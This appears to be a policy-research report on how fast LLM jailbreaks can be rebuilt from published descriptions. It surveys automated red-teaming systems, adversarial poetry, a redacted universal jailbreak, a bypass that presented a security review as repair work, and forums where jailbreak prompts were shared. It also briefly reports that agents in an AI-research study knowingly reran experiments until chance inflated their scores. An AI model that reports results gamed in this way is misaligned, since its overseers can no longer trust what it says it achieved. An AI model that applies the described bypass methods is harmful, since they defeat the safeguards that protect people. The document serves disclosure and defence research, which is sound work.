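METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model takes to do it, so a longer horizon does not mean that the 28 minutes have become three or four. Most of the half hour in Jailbreak Foundry went on coding and tests, and a more capable agent cannot make a target model answer faster. The bigger change should be in which attacks an agent can rebuild. Simple attacks rebuilt from text already worked almost as well as the originals, so most of the room for improvement is in complex attacks, where the agents of 2025 lost up to half of the success rate when they had no code.

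The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

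Increasing the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The progress since late 2025 has been at horizons above 30 minutes, which suggests a real increase in ability rather than an effect of the scale.

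A stronger objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR reported a similar weakness in its update. According to Newsroom America, its staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

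Rebuilding a jailbreak from a full paper is a fairly well-defined task, because the program either runs or fails, a judge can score the answers, and the paper gives a success rate to aim for. An agent with only a vague description must use more judgement to fill in the missing details, although it can still test each guess on the target model.

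## Experiments that start from an abstract or a short description

The abstract of a jailbreak paper usually gives the attack class and a brief reason it works, which puts it at level 2 or 3. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) had AI agents retrieve such abstracts and build attacks from them. They wanted a testing tool that keeps up with new research, so they measured how well the attacks worked, not how closely they matched the originals. This still appears to be the closest anyone has come to testing the assumption behind partial publication.

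### From abstracts to working code

One agent starts with a library of four human-designed attacks and the papers that describe them. It searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year and retrieves their metadata and abstracts. It scores each paper on how new the method is, how much it differs from attacks already in the library, and how well it reportedly worked. It then writes proposals based on the high-scoring papers, describing the weakness, why the attack should work, and how to implement and test it. Some proposals follow a single paper, and others combine ideas from several.

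Another agent turns each proposal into a program and tries it on a sample from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. If the attack works on fewer than 30% of them, the agent revises the program. Attacks that pass are added to the library, and people write none of the code. Mixtral 8x22B, a downloadable model, wrote the proposals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the agents in Jailbreak Foundry.

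Zhou and colleagues mention only metadata and abstracts as the input from new papers. They print the instructions for several of their agents but not for the one that writes proposals, so an agent could have opened the full text. Some of the attack classes had also been public since 2023 or earlier, so the models may have known them from training.

At least one attack avoids the memory problem for the agent that proposed it. The past-tense attack, which rewrites a request in the past tense, was published in July 2024, three months after the agent's model, Mixtral 8x22B, came out. The rebuilt version worked on 31% of requests. But anyone who knows the name of this class knows nearly the whole method, so levels 2 and 4 of the scale are almost the same here. The result is good evidence that withholding prompts protects very little when the idea is this simple, but it is not evidence about attacks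 with more parts.

Zhou and colleagues give individual success rates for three of the attacks their agents built and for three that people designed. The target model was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024.

| Attack | Origin | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural references | Agent's own idea | 48% |
| Few-shot examples | Agent, from published work | 42% |
| Past tense | Agent, from published work | 31% |
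| An expert's universal jailbreak | Human-designed | 63% |
| Automated refinement by a second model | Human-designed | 60% |
| Text-art encoding | Human-designed | 40% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The paper's main text counts eight agent-built attacks, while its appendix lists thirteen, most of them simple changes of style or framing. The best of the three, cultural references, is an attack that Zhou and colleagues call new, so it is evidence of invention rather than rebuilding. The few-shot attack appears elsewhere in the paper as a baseline with the same 42%. That leaves the past-tense attack as the only clear rebuild with its own score, and the paper doesn't compare that score with the original attack's success rate on the same model, so readers can't tell how much less effective the rebuilt version was.

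The results for whole libraries are more impressive. The system succeeded on 78% of requests to Llama 3.1 70B with only agent-built attacks, 75% with only the four human-designed attacks, and 82% with both. The test used 240 requests, so the three-point gap between the agents' library and the human one could easily be chance, but the agents' library was at least roughly as useful.

How did a set of attacks that individually worked less than half the time reach 78%? Suppose an attacker tries the three attacks with known rates on every request, and that they succeed or fail independently. At least one would work on

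1 − (0.52 × 0.58 × 0.69) = 79%

of requests. Real attacks aren't independent, because some requests are hard for all of them, but the system also had other attacks to draw on and could apply several to one request. Choosing well mattered too. In a test on OpenAI's GPT-4o with the full library, picking attacks at random cut the success rate from 69% to 12%. A mediocre rebuild can therefore still be dangerous in the hands of someone who has several and keeps a record of what works.

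The paper's best-known results are success rates of 82% on Llama 3.1 70B and 28% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where most other methods scored 5% or less. Both come from the full library, which included the expert's jailbreak as a ready-made recipe. That recipe alone worked on 14% of the requests to Claude, and Zhou and colleagues report no agent-only result for that model, so the 28% is poor evidence of how well attacks can be rebuilt from descriptions. Both models are also two years old.

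The paper also doesn't give a rebuild time. A test run took 4 hours and 25 minutes, or 1.1 minutes per request, but that is the time to use the finished library. Building the library took 82 queries to AI models, which is consistent with a process of hours at most.

### Systems that take a strategy as input

Other systems are given a strategy directly instead of searching for papers. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one that normally starts with no strategies. An attacker model writes a jailbreak, the target answers, and a third model scores the answer. When one attempt scores higher than another, a summarising model identifies what changed and stores it as a strategy, with a name, a short definition and an example prompt. The attacker uses the stored strategies in later attempts.

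Liu and colleagues then gave the system seven human-designed strategies from academic papers. The only human work was rewriting each one in the library's format. That format includes an example, so the system received more than an abstract description, closer to level 5 than to level 3.

The seven strategies raised success rates by only 0.6 to 8.1 percentage points across two attacker models, two targets and two points at which to add the strategies. The 8.1-point gain is doubtful because it is measured from a score of 73.8% on GPT-4 Turbo without the strategies, while the paper's main results give 83.8% for what appears to be the same pairing. Against that higher baseline, the gain becomes a small loss. The other pairings gained between 1.7 and 5.1 points, and with 400 requests, most gains of that size could be due to chance.

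The comparison matters because its control received no human strategies, which is rare in this literature. That control ended with 56 or 73 strategies of its own. This is an example of what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, since the system did nearly as well without the papers. But according to Zhou and colleagues, preparing it took about 60,000 queries. A person can't search on that scale, and might gain far more from seven good ideas. Liu and colleagues compared final success rates, not the time taken to reach them, so they could have missed a large saving in time.

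Another of their tests shows how much success depends on the model using the strategies. They gave other attacker models a fixed library of 21 strategies that the system had learned with one small model. Against the same target, Llama 3 70B, the weakest attacker succeeded on 41% of requests and the strongest on 59%.

A reimplemented attack can perform very poorly. In January 2024, Zeng and colleagues published an attack that rewords harmful requests using 40 persuasion techniques. HarmBench's version uses the top five, and its success rate averaged 16.6% across the benchmark's models, compared with 25.3% for the same requests with no jailbreak. Liu and colleagues ran the persuasion attack themselves on eight models and got 11.1%.

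The low score shows that having the idea and a program that runs doesn't guarantee a working attack. It doesn't show that the persuasion idea is useless without its original implementation. The benchmark's test conditions may differ from the original ones, and persuasive rewording can change a request so much that the answer no longer counts as harmful. Zeng and colleagues had also trained a model specifically to do the rewording, so a version that relied on a less suitable model would be weaker for that reason alone.

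Persuasion did much better when the attackers were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four such models the same instructions, which included some persuasive strategies. For each of 70 harmful requests, each attacker then held a ten-turn conversation on its own with each of nine target models. The attackers wrote every message after a neutral greeting, so the strategies served as a short description at level 2 or 3. The researchers' effort went into writing the instructions, although anyone who copied those would have a recipe.

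The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests received the highest possible harm score in at least one pairing of attacker and target. The four attackers and nine targets made 36 pairings with ten turns each, so every request had up to 360 chances. Only 2.3% to 7.9% of individual replies, depending on the subject, received the top score, which required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than 4.3% of them. The attackers clearly made a large difference, but the 97% rate applies to an adversary who can try all 36 pairings.

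Results for individual models show that a description's usefulness depends heavily on both the attacker and the target. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90% of requests, and Grok 3 Mini on 87%. Qwen3 235B did so on only 13% with the same instructions. It often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes switched from attacking to defending against the jailbreak. Targets varied just as much. Attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%, or two requests out of 70.

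Hagendorff and colleagues also found that the attacking models mostly kept to the strategies people had given them, adding little of their own as they turned those strategies into conversations. If this is typical, publishing a new attack class gives such a model the part it is least able to produce. *AutoDAN-Turbo* is evidence against this, since its agents found dozens of strategies unaided, but they had far more attempts.

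### Text compared with code

*Genesis* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) compared descriptions with code more directly, though for a related kind of attack. Its system hides instructions in web pages to hijack AI agents that browse the web. The system records what it learns from each attempt, as a plain-language description or as code, and uses the records later. With GPT-4o running both the attacker and the browsing agent, it succeeded on 53.0% of tasks within ten attempts when it could store both kinds of record. The success rate was 48.8% with text alone, 32.4% with code alone, and 29.9% with the recording module removed.

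So descriptions accounted for most of the benefit, and code alone added very little. The pattern was the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is the opposite of what someone who explains the mechanism but withholds the code would hope for. However, the comparison favors descriptions, because the same model wrote and read them. It wrote them immediately after observing the attacks, and there was every reason to include what it would need. A researcher who describes an attack publicly and wants to avoid helping attackers writes very differently.

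### Knowing a method and making it work

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment on AI research, rather than jailbreaks, that separates the value of knowing an idea from the difficulty of carrying it out. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way of training language models and measured their success against a recent human method. The first two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen that method, and each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

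Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too but gave up after several discouraging experiments. Owen and Bye also describe a run in which Fable 5 received the paper's text, a full written account (level 4). None of these attempts matched the original.

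Jailbreaks should be easier to rebuild than training methods because feedback is much quicker and clearer. An agent testing a training method must wait for an expensive run and then decide whether a small improvement is real. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues more generally that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. The Epoch AI result is therefore better evidence that ideas are valuable in themselves than that jailbreaks are hard to rebuild.

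In the same study, the first two models both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. An agent rebuilding a jailbreak could likewise report only its luckiest tries. Owen and Bye had to check the agents' work by hand, and a rebuilt attack needs the same independent check.

### The missing experiment

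No published experiment appears to vary how detailed the description is while keeping the jailbreak the same. Fang and colleagues varied whether the agents had code and how good their specification was, but always started from a full paper. Zhou and colleagues started from abstracts, but didn't give other agents the full papers for comparison.

The nearest existing design concerns the speed of training an AI model. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. For each of 19 improvements to the record, an agent received the previous record-holder's program and had to match the next record. It got either no hint, a sketch of the new code, a description in ordinary language, a short paper, or some combination of the hints. The score was the share of the improvement that the agent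 recovered:

(old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the old record was ten minutes and the new one eight, an agent that reached nine minutes would score 50%. The agents, all based on models from early 2025 or earlier, struggled even with detailed hints. Much stronger agents exist now, so that result is out of date. The design is still useful because it keeps the task, the starting point and the measure fixed, and changes only what the agent reads.

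A version for jailbreaks would need six groups:

| Group | What the rebuilder receives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The target model and the harmful requests | How quickly someone finds any jailbreak unaided |
| Level 1 | News that a jailbreak exists | Whether the news alone speeds up or prolongs the search |
| Level 2 | The name of the attack class | The value of knowing where to look |
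| Level 3 | An explanation of the mechanism | The value of knowing why it works |
| Level 4 | The full method, without code | What remains to be worked out once the method is clear |
| Level 5 | The prompts or code | The best result that copying can achieve |

The experiment needs the control group as a baseline for every rebuild time. The researchers should record every successful jailbreak and whether it belongs to the class described. Someone in the control group may find a different attack that does as much harm, and someone in the level 3 group may ignore the description and use an attack they already know.

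The attacks must also be newer than the agents' training data. Coordinated disclosure is a source of such attacks, because researchers tell the developer first and publish later, and until then only they and the developer know about the attack. The developer could provide a frozen copy of the model from before the fix, so that the experiment doesn't expose a deployed system and every group attacks the same target. The set should include both simple and complex attacks, because existing evidence suggests that they behave differently.

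METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows one way to measure time saved. The pilot randomly assigned people to one of two AI models and gave everyone the same programming task, with eight hours of active work each. Those using the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of roughly 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4). A jailbreak experiment could randomly assign descriptions instead of models and calculate the speed-up in the same way. It should also report how many people had no working attack when time ran out, because averaging only the successes would underestimate the time needed to turn each description into a working attack.

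The experiment would need about 558 runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 70%, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each of the six groups needs about 93 independent runs. At half an hour per run, the average in Jailbreak Foundry, that would take about 280 hours of agent time, which could be split among many agents. Repeated runs on one attack tend to succeed or fail together, so it would be better to use many attacks than to repeat a few. Running the test with people would cost far more, and each person could rebuild a given attack only once, because afterward they would know how it works.

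## Cases in which the prompts were withheld

Without a controlled experiment, the closest evidence comes from real attacks whose discoverers published a description but withheld the prompts. Measuring the rebuild time in such a case requires a dated description, a dated success by someone else, and a reason to believe that this second person had no detailed instructions. Most recent cases have a clearly dated description but no record of an outsider rebuilding the attack.

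### Adversarial poetry

On November 19, 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that models often answered harmful requests written as poems. Most of them work at Icaro Lab, a group linked to the firm DexAI and Sapienza University of Rome. The researchers attribute the result to safety training that teaches models to recognise harmful requests in ordinary prose, an ability that carries over poorly to unusual styles.

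Bisconti and colleagues named the attack class, explained the suspected mechanism and gave success rates by model and subject. They withheld the poems themselves and printed a harmless one about baking instead. This is a level 3 description with a sample of the style added. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reported that the researchers had contacted all the affected companies before publishing, and that only Anthropic responded.

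The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, and sent each one once to 25 models from nine companies. A panel of three downloadable models judged the answers, and people checked a sample. On average, 62% of the answers were judged unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to every poem, while GPT-5 nano gave none. The marking rules counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe even when the answer contained no usable instructions, so 62% is probably higher than the share of poems that would have helped a criminal.

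Bisconti and colleagues then used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse. The average success rate rose from 8% for the plain requests to 43% for the verse versions. For DeepSeek's models, it rose from 10% to 72%, but for Anthropic's only from 2% to 5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose.

DeepSeek-R1 received five of the withheld poems as style examples, so the 43% success rate of its conversions doesn't show how well someone with no talent for poetry could rebuild the attack from the paper alone. That person would have had only the description and the poem about baking. The conversions do show that someone who has a few working poems can produce more with almost no effort, since each request went through the converter once and nobody adapted the result to a particular target model.

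The two sets of requests also covered different subjects, so the 19-point difference between the two figures doesn't measure the loss from automation. The handwritten poems did best on hacking, which was the subject of six of the 20. The seven that the results list under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons averaged 53%. Converted requests in the benchmark's nearest category, which also includes explosives, averaged 45%. The gap between these two groups is about eight points, though the individual requests still differed.

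### Who has checked the poems

Within weeks, João Queiroz, a researcher at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora in Brazil, argued in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) that withholding the poems makes it harder for other researchers to validate the result. The objection is stronger because language models wrote the 1,200 converted poems and did most of the judging, which Queiroz considered circular. The security expert Bruce Schneier also disagreed with the decision to withhold the poems in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*.

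The paper contains errors, which makes it important to check its results. Its text puts the success rate of the handwritten poems on Anthropic's Claude models at 45% to 55%, but its results table gives 10%, 35% and 45% for the three models tested. The abstract reports that verse raised success rates by up to 18 times, while the introduction reports up to three times. The larger figure seems to come from one model, Qwen3 Max, which went from 3% to 55%. Outside readers can find these discrepancies but can't resolve them by running the poems again.

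Secrecy also makes a failed rebuild hard to interpret. If an outsider writes 20 poems and the models refuse them all, the original result may have been exaggerated, or the outsider's poems may have been worse. Maple and colleagues propose a compromise for benchmarks like theirs, in which researchers would keep the prompts, outputs and scoring records in secure storage and let authorised auditors or trusted reviewers examine them under controlled conditions. This would address Queiroz's point about validation without making the poems public. It would be less help to researchers outside the trusted group who wanted to build on the work.

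There appears to be no record of anyone independently rebuilding the attack. Queiroz wrote in December 2025 that no one had yet independently replicated the effect, and proposed testing it in Portuguese. Promptfoo's *Adversarial Poetry Jailbreak*, an entry in a public database of language model weaknesses, attributes the findings to the original paper and does not report any independent reproduction.

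The same laboratory, whose members had the original poems, did the follow-up work. In January, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) moved from verse to storytelling and again withheld the prompts, this time with the models' answers too. It describes its template only in general terms because full disclosure "would enable straightforward replication". In May, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) found in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* that no single poetic device accounts for the effect.

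The lack of published rebuilds is weak evidence that the attack is hard to rebuild. Queiroz noted that WIRED, The Guardian and many other outlets had already covered the study, so a great many people had read the description by the end of 2025. Anyone who then wrote a successful poem had little reason to publish a paper about it, and criminals had good reason to keep it secret. eWeek reported that anyone who can write a few stanzas could carry out the attack. If so, rebuilding it might take only minutes and would leave no trace.

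Although this attack is easy to try, nobody seems to have measured how often a stranger's first poem succeeds. The closest available figure is the 31% success rate that Zhou and colleagues' agents achieved against a 2024 model with the past-tense attack, another simple change of style. A stranger's poems might do about as well against a similarly weak model, but would probably do much worse against the models that resisted the original poems.

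### A research tool that became a jailbreak

Rich Barton-Cooper, who later wrote the disclosure proposal with Gleave, came across a universal jailbreak while working on something else. In August 2025 Barton-Cooper was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, building a tool that wrote realistic records of AI agents misbehaving, to train monitors to catch such behaviour. Barton-Cooper planned to release the tool's code, but on September 9 began to wonder whether somebody could misuse its main prompt, and tried adapting it.

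Getting a version that worked reliably on one model took two to three hours. It took about three days to confirm that the attack worked on three of the four leading models tried, with no changes for individual models.

Barton-Cooper took two to three hours to discover the jailbreak, starting from a prompt that already contained most of the attack and whose every part Barton-Cooper had designed. A stranger who knew only the general idea would have been in a much weaker position. But if the code had been released as planned, every reader would have had the same starting point. None of them would have needed a description of the jailbreak, because the tool already contained most of it, though its author had not realised this.

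Barton-Cooper published a redacted account in 2026, after testing the finished prompt on 23 models from seven companies. The test used 179 requests for help with weapons or hacking, and only answers that received the judge's highest score counted as successes. The success rate was between 84% and 100% on the nine most vulnerable models. It was zero on three recent Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5), although the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered every request.

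A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also reviewed some of the biology answers from Gemini and Grok models. The instructions were sometimes incomplete or wrong, but the reviewer judged that the models had given extensive, usable detail on subjects with a particularly high risk of misuse.

Barton-Cooper also ran the same prompt with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning cut the success rate on Kimi K2.5 from 99% to 24% but raised it on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 92% to 99%. Somebody who had copied the attack perfectly could therefore conclude that it had failed, just because they used a different reasoning setting.

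In the second, Barton-Cooper removed the prompt's six components one at a time. Five mattered for at least one model, and the sixth made no real difference. Removing the most important one cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, but the attack still worked on 47% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro. An incomplete rebuild could be useless against one model and still dangerous on another. This fits the prediction that complex attacks lose more effectiveness than simple ones when the reader has to fill in gaps, though Barton-Cooper, unlike such a reader, knew what the missing parts were.

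The public account names the kinds of technique involved, all of them already documented by other researchers, but doesn't identify the components in those results or explain how the prompt combined them. It is roughly a level 2 description, with some of level 3.

Barton-Cooper's reasons for publishing that much were that none of the techniques was new, that defenders and the public would learn from the results which models were still exposed, and that the affected companies had had time to act. Barton-Cooper had started contacting them in September 2025 and had shared the full prompt with those that could be reached. Some fixed the weakness, while others kept releasing new models without addressing it. AI companies and government safety institutes can ask for the unredacted version.

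Barton-Cooper was openly unsure about the decision and worried that the account might let someone reconstruct a similar attack. A list of the most vulnerable models also shows attackers which ones to target, which is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard.

Developers had presumably prepared for many of the older techniques individually, but a combination of them still worked. Knowing this helps a reader decide where to search, which weakens the argument that nothing in the prompt was new. However, Barton-Cooper was not the only source of this information, since FAR.AI had also built universal jailbreaks by combining public techniques.

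Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker with a large following, posted an attack that used much the same central idea and worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Barton-Cooper's version was slightly older, but Pliny posted before the redacted account was published, so Pliny cannot have worked from that account. Barton-Cooper considers this a case of independent discovery and a sign that the weakness is a natural one for attackers to find.

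This also makes it harder to tell whether anyone has rebuilt the attack since. No rebuild is known, and if one appeared, its maker might have used Barton-Cooper's description, Pliny's post or neither. The timestamped private submissions that Maple and colleagues recommend would at least establish who had what and when.

### The Fable 5 bypass

In June 2026, a jailbreak that very few people had seen led Anthropic to withdraw two of the most capable AI models then available. The company had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with unusually strict safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of approved partners. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, after learning of a report that described a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying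 Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The public learned about the method in stages. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gave a one-sentence, level 2 description of it as little more than a request to fix faults in a particular piece of software. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, with no written details of its concern.

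Katie Moussouris, a specialist in the disclosure of software flaws who runs Luta Security, gave a fuller account on June 14. Anthropic had shown her the unpublished report. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave the models code with flaws that were already known or that they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as repair work. They then took several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

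Moussouris printed the wording of the successful request, which is level 5 for that part of the method, but only mentioned the manual steps. On June 30, Anthropic added that the report came from researchers at Amazon and that the model had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic, which had the report, found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. These tests reproduced the attack's results but not the bypass, because the other models did not need one. They suggest that the jailbreak gave an attacker little that was not already available elsewhere.

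Outsiders who read the one-sentence description had between one hour and about four and a half hours to test it on Fable 5. The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. Willison (2026) was quoting the company's statement by 9:01 p.m., and ran a script that checked every minute or so whether the model still responded. Fable 5 stopped responding at 9:59 p.m., and was already unavailable when Moussouris published the fuller account.

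When Fable 5 returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. No member of the public ever had both the detailed description and the original target, so the case gives no rebuild time, though it probably would have been short. Moussouris pointed out that defenders repair code and test the repair every day. Many programmers may therefore have come close to the bypass without trying to attack anything, so withholding the wording of such a request protects very little.

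Moussouris and Anthropic also disagreed over whether the technique counted as a jailbreak. Moussouris thought it did not, and predicted that any attempt to block it would make the model worse at defensive work. Anthropic called it a borderline case. As a safety margin, the company had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the technique got some of these through without unlocking the abilities the safeguards were meant to restrict. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. The dispute was one reason Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity.

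News coverage made it easy to confuse this bypass with another. Soon after the launch, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots as proof. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic argued that Pliny had persuaded the model to keep talking after it refused, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious misuse.

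Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, blamed Pliny's post for the suspension, but was writing two weeks before Anthropic named Amazon. Anthropic later traced the order to the Amazon report. This explanation is more convincing because Moussouris, who had read the report, described something quite different from Pliny's method. Someone trying to rebuild "the Fable 5 jailbreak" from press reports in mid-June could easily have rebuilt the wrong one.

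Hall's article is more useful for its findings on older attacks. Hall writes for 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks and keeps a catalogue of them. When 0DIN ran the catalogue against Fable 5 at launch, 11 of the attacks worked, compared with 91 in the same test on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension interrupted the Fable 5 tests, so the true number may have been higher.

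0DIN already had the recipes, so this was copying rather than rebuilding. But even without any news of the Amazon report, an attacker with access to a similar collection would have had 11 other jailbreaks on the first day. It is unclear how useful those were, because Hall doesn't give their success rates or say what kind of help each one obtained. They may all have been narrow or minor, which would be consistent with Anthropic's statement on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

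### Three attacks from 2024

AI developers disclosed some of the best-known earlier attacks. Anthropic published an account of many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024, and Microsoft described Crescendo the same month and Skeleton Key in June. Those accounts explained the methods fully enough to count as level 4 or higher, so a quick rebuild of any of these attacks would be weak evidence of how quickly abstract descriptions can be rebuilt.

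The dates of the first outside implementations would still be a useful historical baseline, from a time when AI agents were much less capable of doing the work. Nobody seems to have recorded them. The date of the earliest public code would not show when the first working version was written, because somebody could have written one by hand on the first day and never posted it.

### The cases by level of detail and time

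Of the attacks whose discoverers withheld something, UK AISI's boundary point attack is the only one that outsiders are known to have rebuilt in a known amount of time. The table lists it and the other cases in order of publication.

| Case | First public description | Level of detail | What the discoverers withheld | Time to the first outside rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | April 2024 | 4 or higher | Not a test of withholding | Unknown |
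| Crescendo | April 2024 | 4 or higher | Not a test of withholding | Unknown |
| Skeleton Key | June 2024 | 4 or higher | Not a test of withholding | Unknown |
| Adversarial poetry | November 19, 2025 | 3, with a harmless sample | The handwritten poems | Unknown; no independent rebuild on record |
| Adversarial tales | January 2026 | 2 to 3 | Prompts and the models' answers | Unknown |
| Boundary point attack | February 2026 | 3 to 4 | Code, attack strings and parts of the algorithm | Several weeks, with the discoverers' help |
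| Fable 5 bypass | June 12, 2026 | 2 at first; partly 5 from June 14 | The report itself and the manual steps | Unknown; access to the model ended on June 12 |
| Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak | 2026 | 2 to 3 | The prompt and how its parts fit together | Unknown; Pliny's similar attack was an independent discovery |

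## What people do with published jailbreaks

Attackers have easier options than rebuilding a jailbreak from a description. They can copy someone else's prompt, adapt it when it stops working, or find an attack of their own. Withholding the exact prompt mainly hinders people who copy, so how much it helps depends on how common each approach is. The evidence comes from prompt-sharing forums, AI companies' reports on misuse, and interviews with former members of a terrorist group.

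### Prompts shared in 2023

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. They searched 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified jailbreaks mostly by users' own labels, then checked the prompts by hand.

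Most of the prompts they found look like copies with small changes. The researchers sorted the prompts by textual similarity into 131 families, which they call "communities". About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. These small families appeared in two sources on average and lasted 42 days. The larger ones reached seven sources and lasted 208 days, perhaps because users passed on and varied the prompts that worked.

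Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Only 28 refined prompts for more than 100 days. They shared nine each on average, so they contributed at most about 18% of the collection. The most active account posted 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

Even ready-made prompts spread slowly, reaching the websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because users had asked one another to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection.

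Shen and colleagues also tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest families. Five worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest of those five had been online for over 240 days, though this doesn't prove that it kept working on the deployed chatbot. The success rates also include questions on subjects such as financial advice, which models often answered without a jailbreak, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of all the questions that way. The average jailbreak raised GPT-3.5's answer rate on illegal activity from 5% to 52%.

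Adapting an old prompt took little work. The 55 prompts had an average success rate of 67% on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but only 10% on the November version, which suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard. The researchers then had software reword the prompts slightly. The best prompt's success rate on the November version rose from 48% to as much as 86%, and improving on a blocked prompt's score took fewer than ten rewrites on average.

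The researchers could recognise copied prompts but not rebuilt ones, since a rebuilt prompt and an independently invented one would both look new. The collection also misses people who used jailbreaks without posting them. The researchers found the Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT", so they would have missed groups that weren't listed there. In 2023 there was also little research for anyone to rebuild jailbreaks from.

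### Hackers and criminals

AI companies can see attempts that nobody posts. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that hackers often give its Gemini model a false professional role to get help with finding software flaws. One hacking group wrote a cover story to fit the devices it was studying, so it had at least adapted the idea to its own target. Google doesn't say where the group got the idea. Role-play was already common in the prompts from 2023, and it is simple enough for anyone to invent.

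Copying is easier to recognise in PROMPTSPY, malicious software for Android phones. Its code contains a fixed prompt that every copy of the software reuses, including a harmless-looking role meant to get past Gemini's safety filters. Google could read the prompt in the code, but couldn't tell from it whether the author had copied the prompt, rebuilt it from a description or invented it.

Some attackers can pay someone else to do the jailbreaking. Google reported in February 2026 that services such as Xanthorox were appearing in illicit marketplaces, and listed them under the heading "underground jailbreak ecosystem". If the seller does the jailbreaking, the customer needs neither a recipe nor a description, so one person able to rebuild an attack could supply many who can't. Google's May report also described attackers who create accounts automatically, which makes losing one after a failed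 attempt less of a setback.

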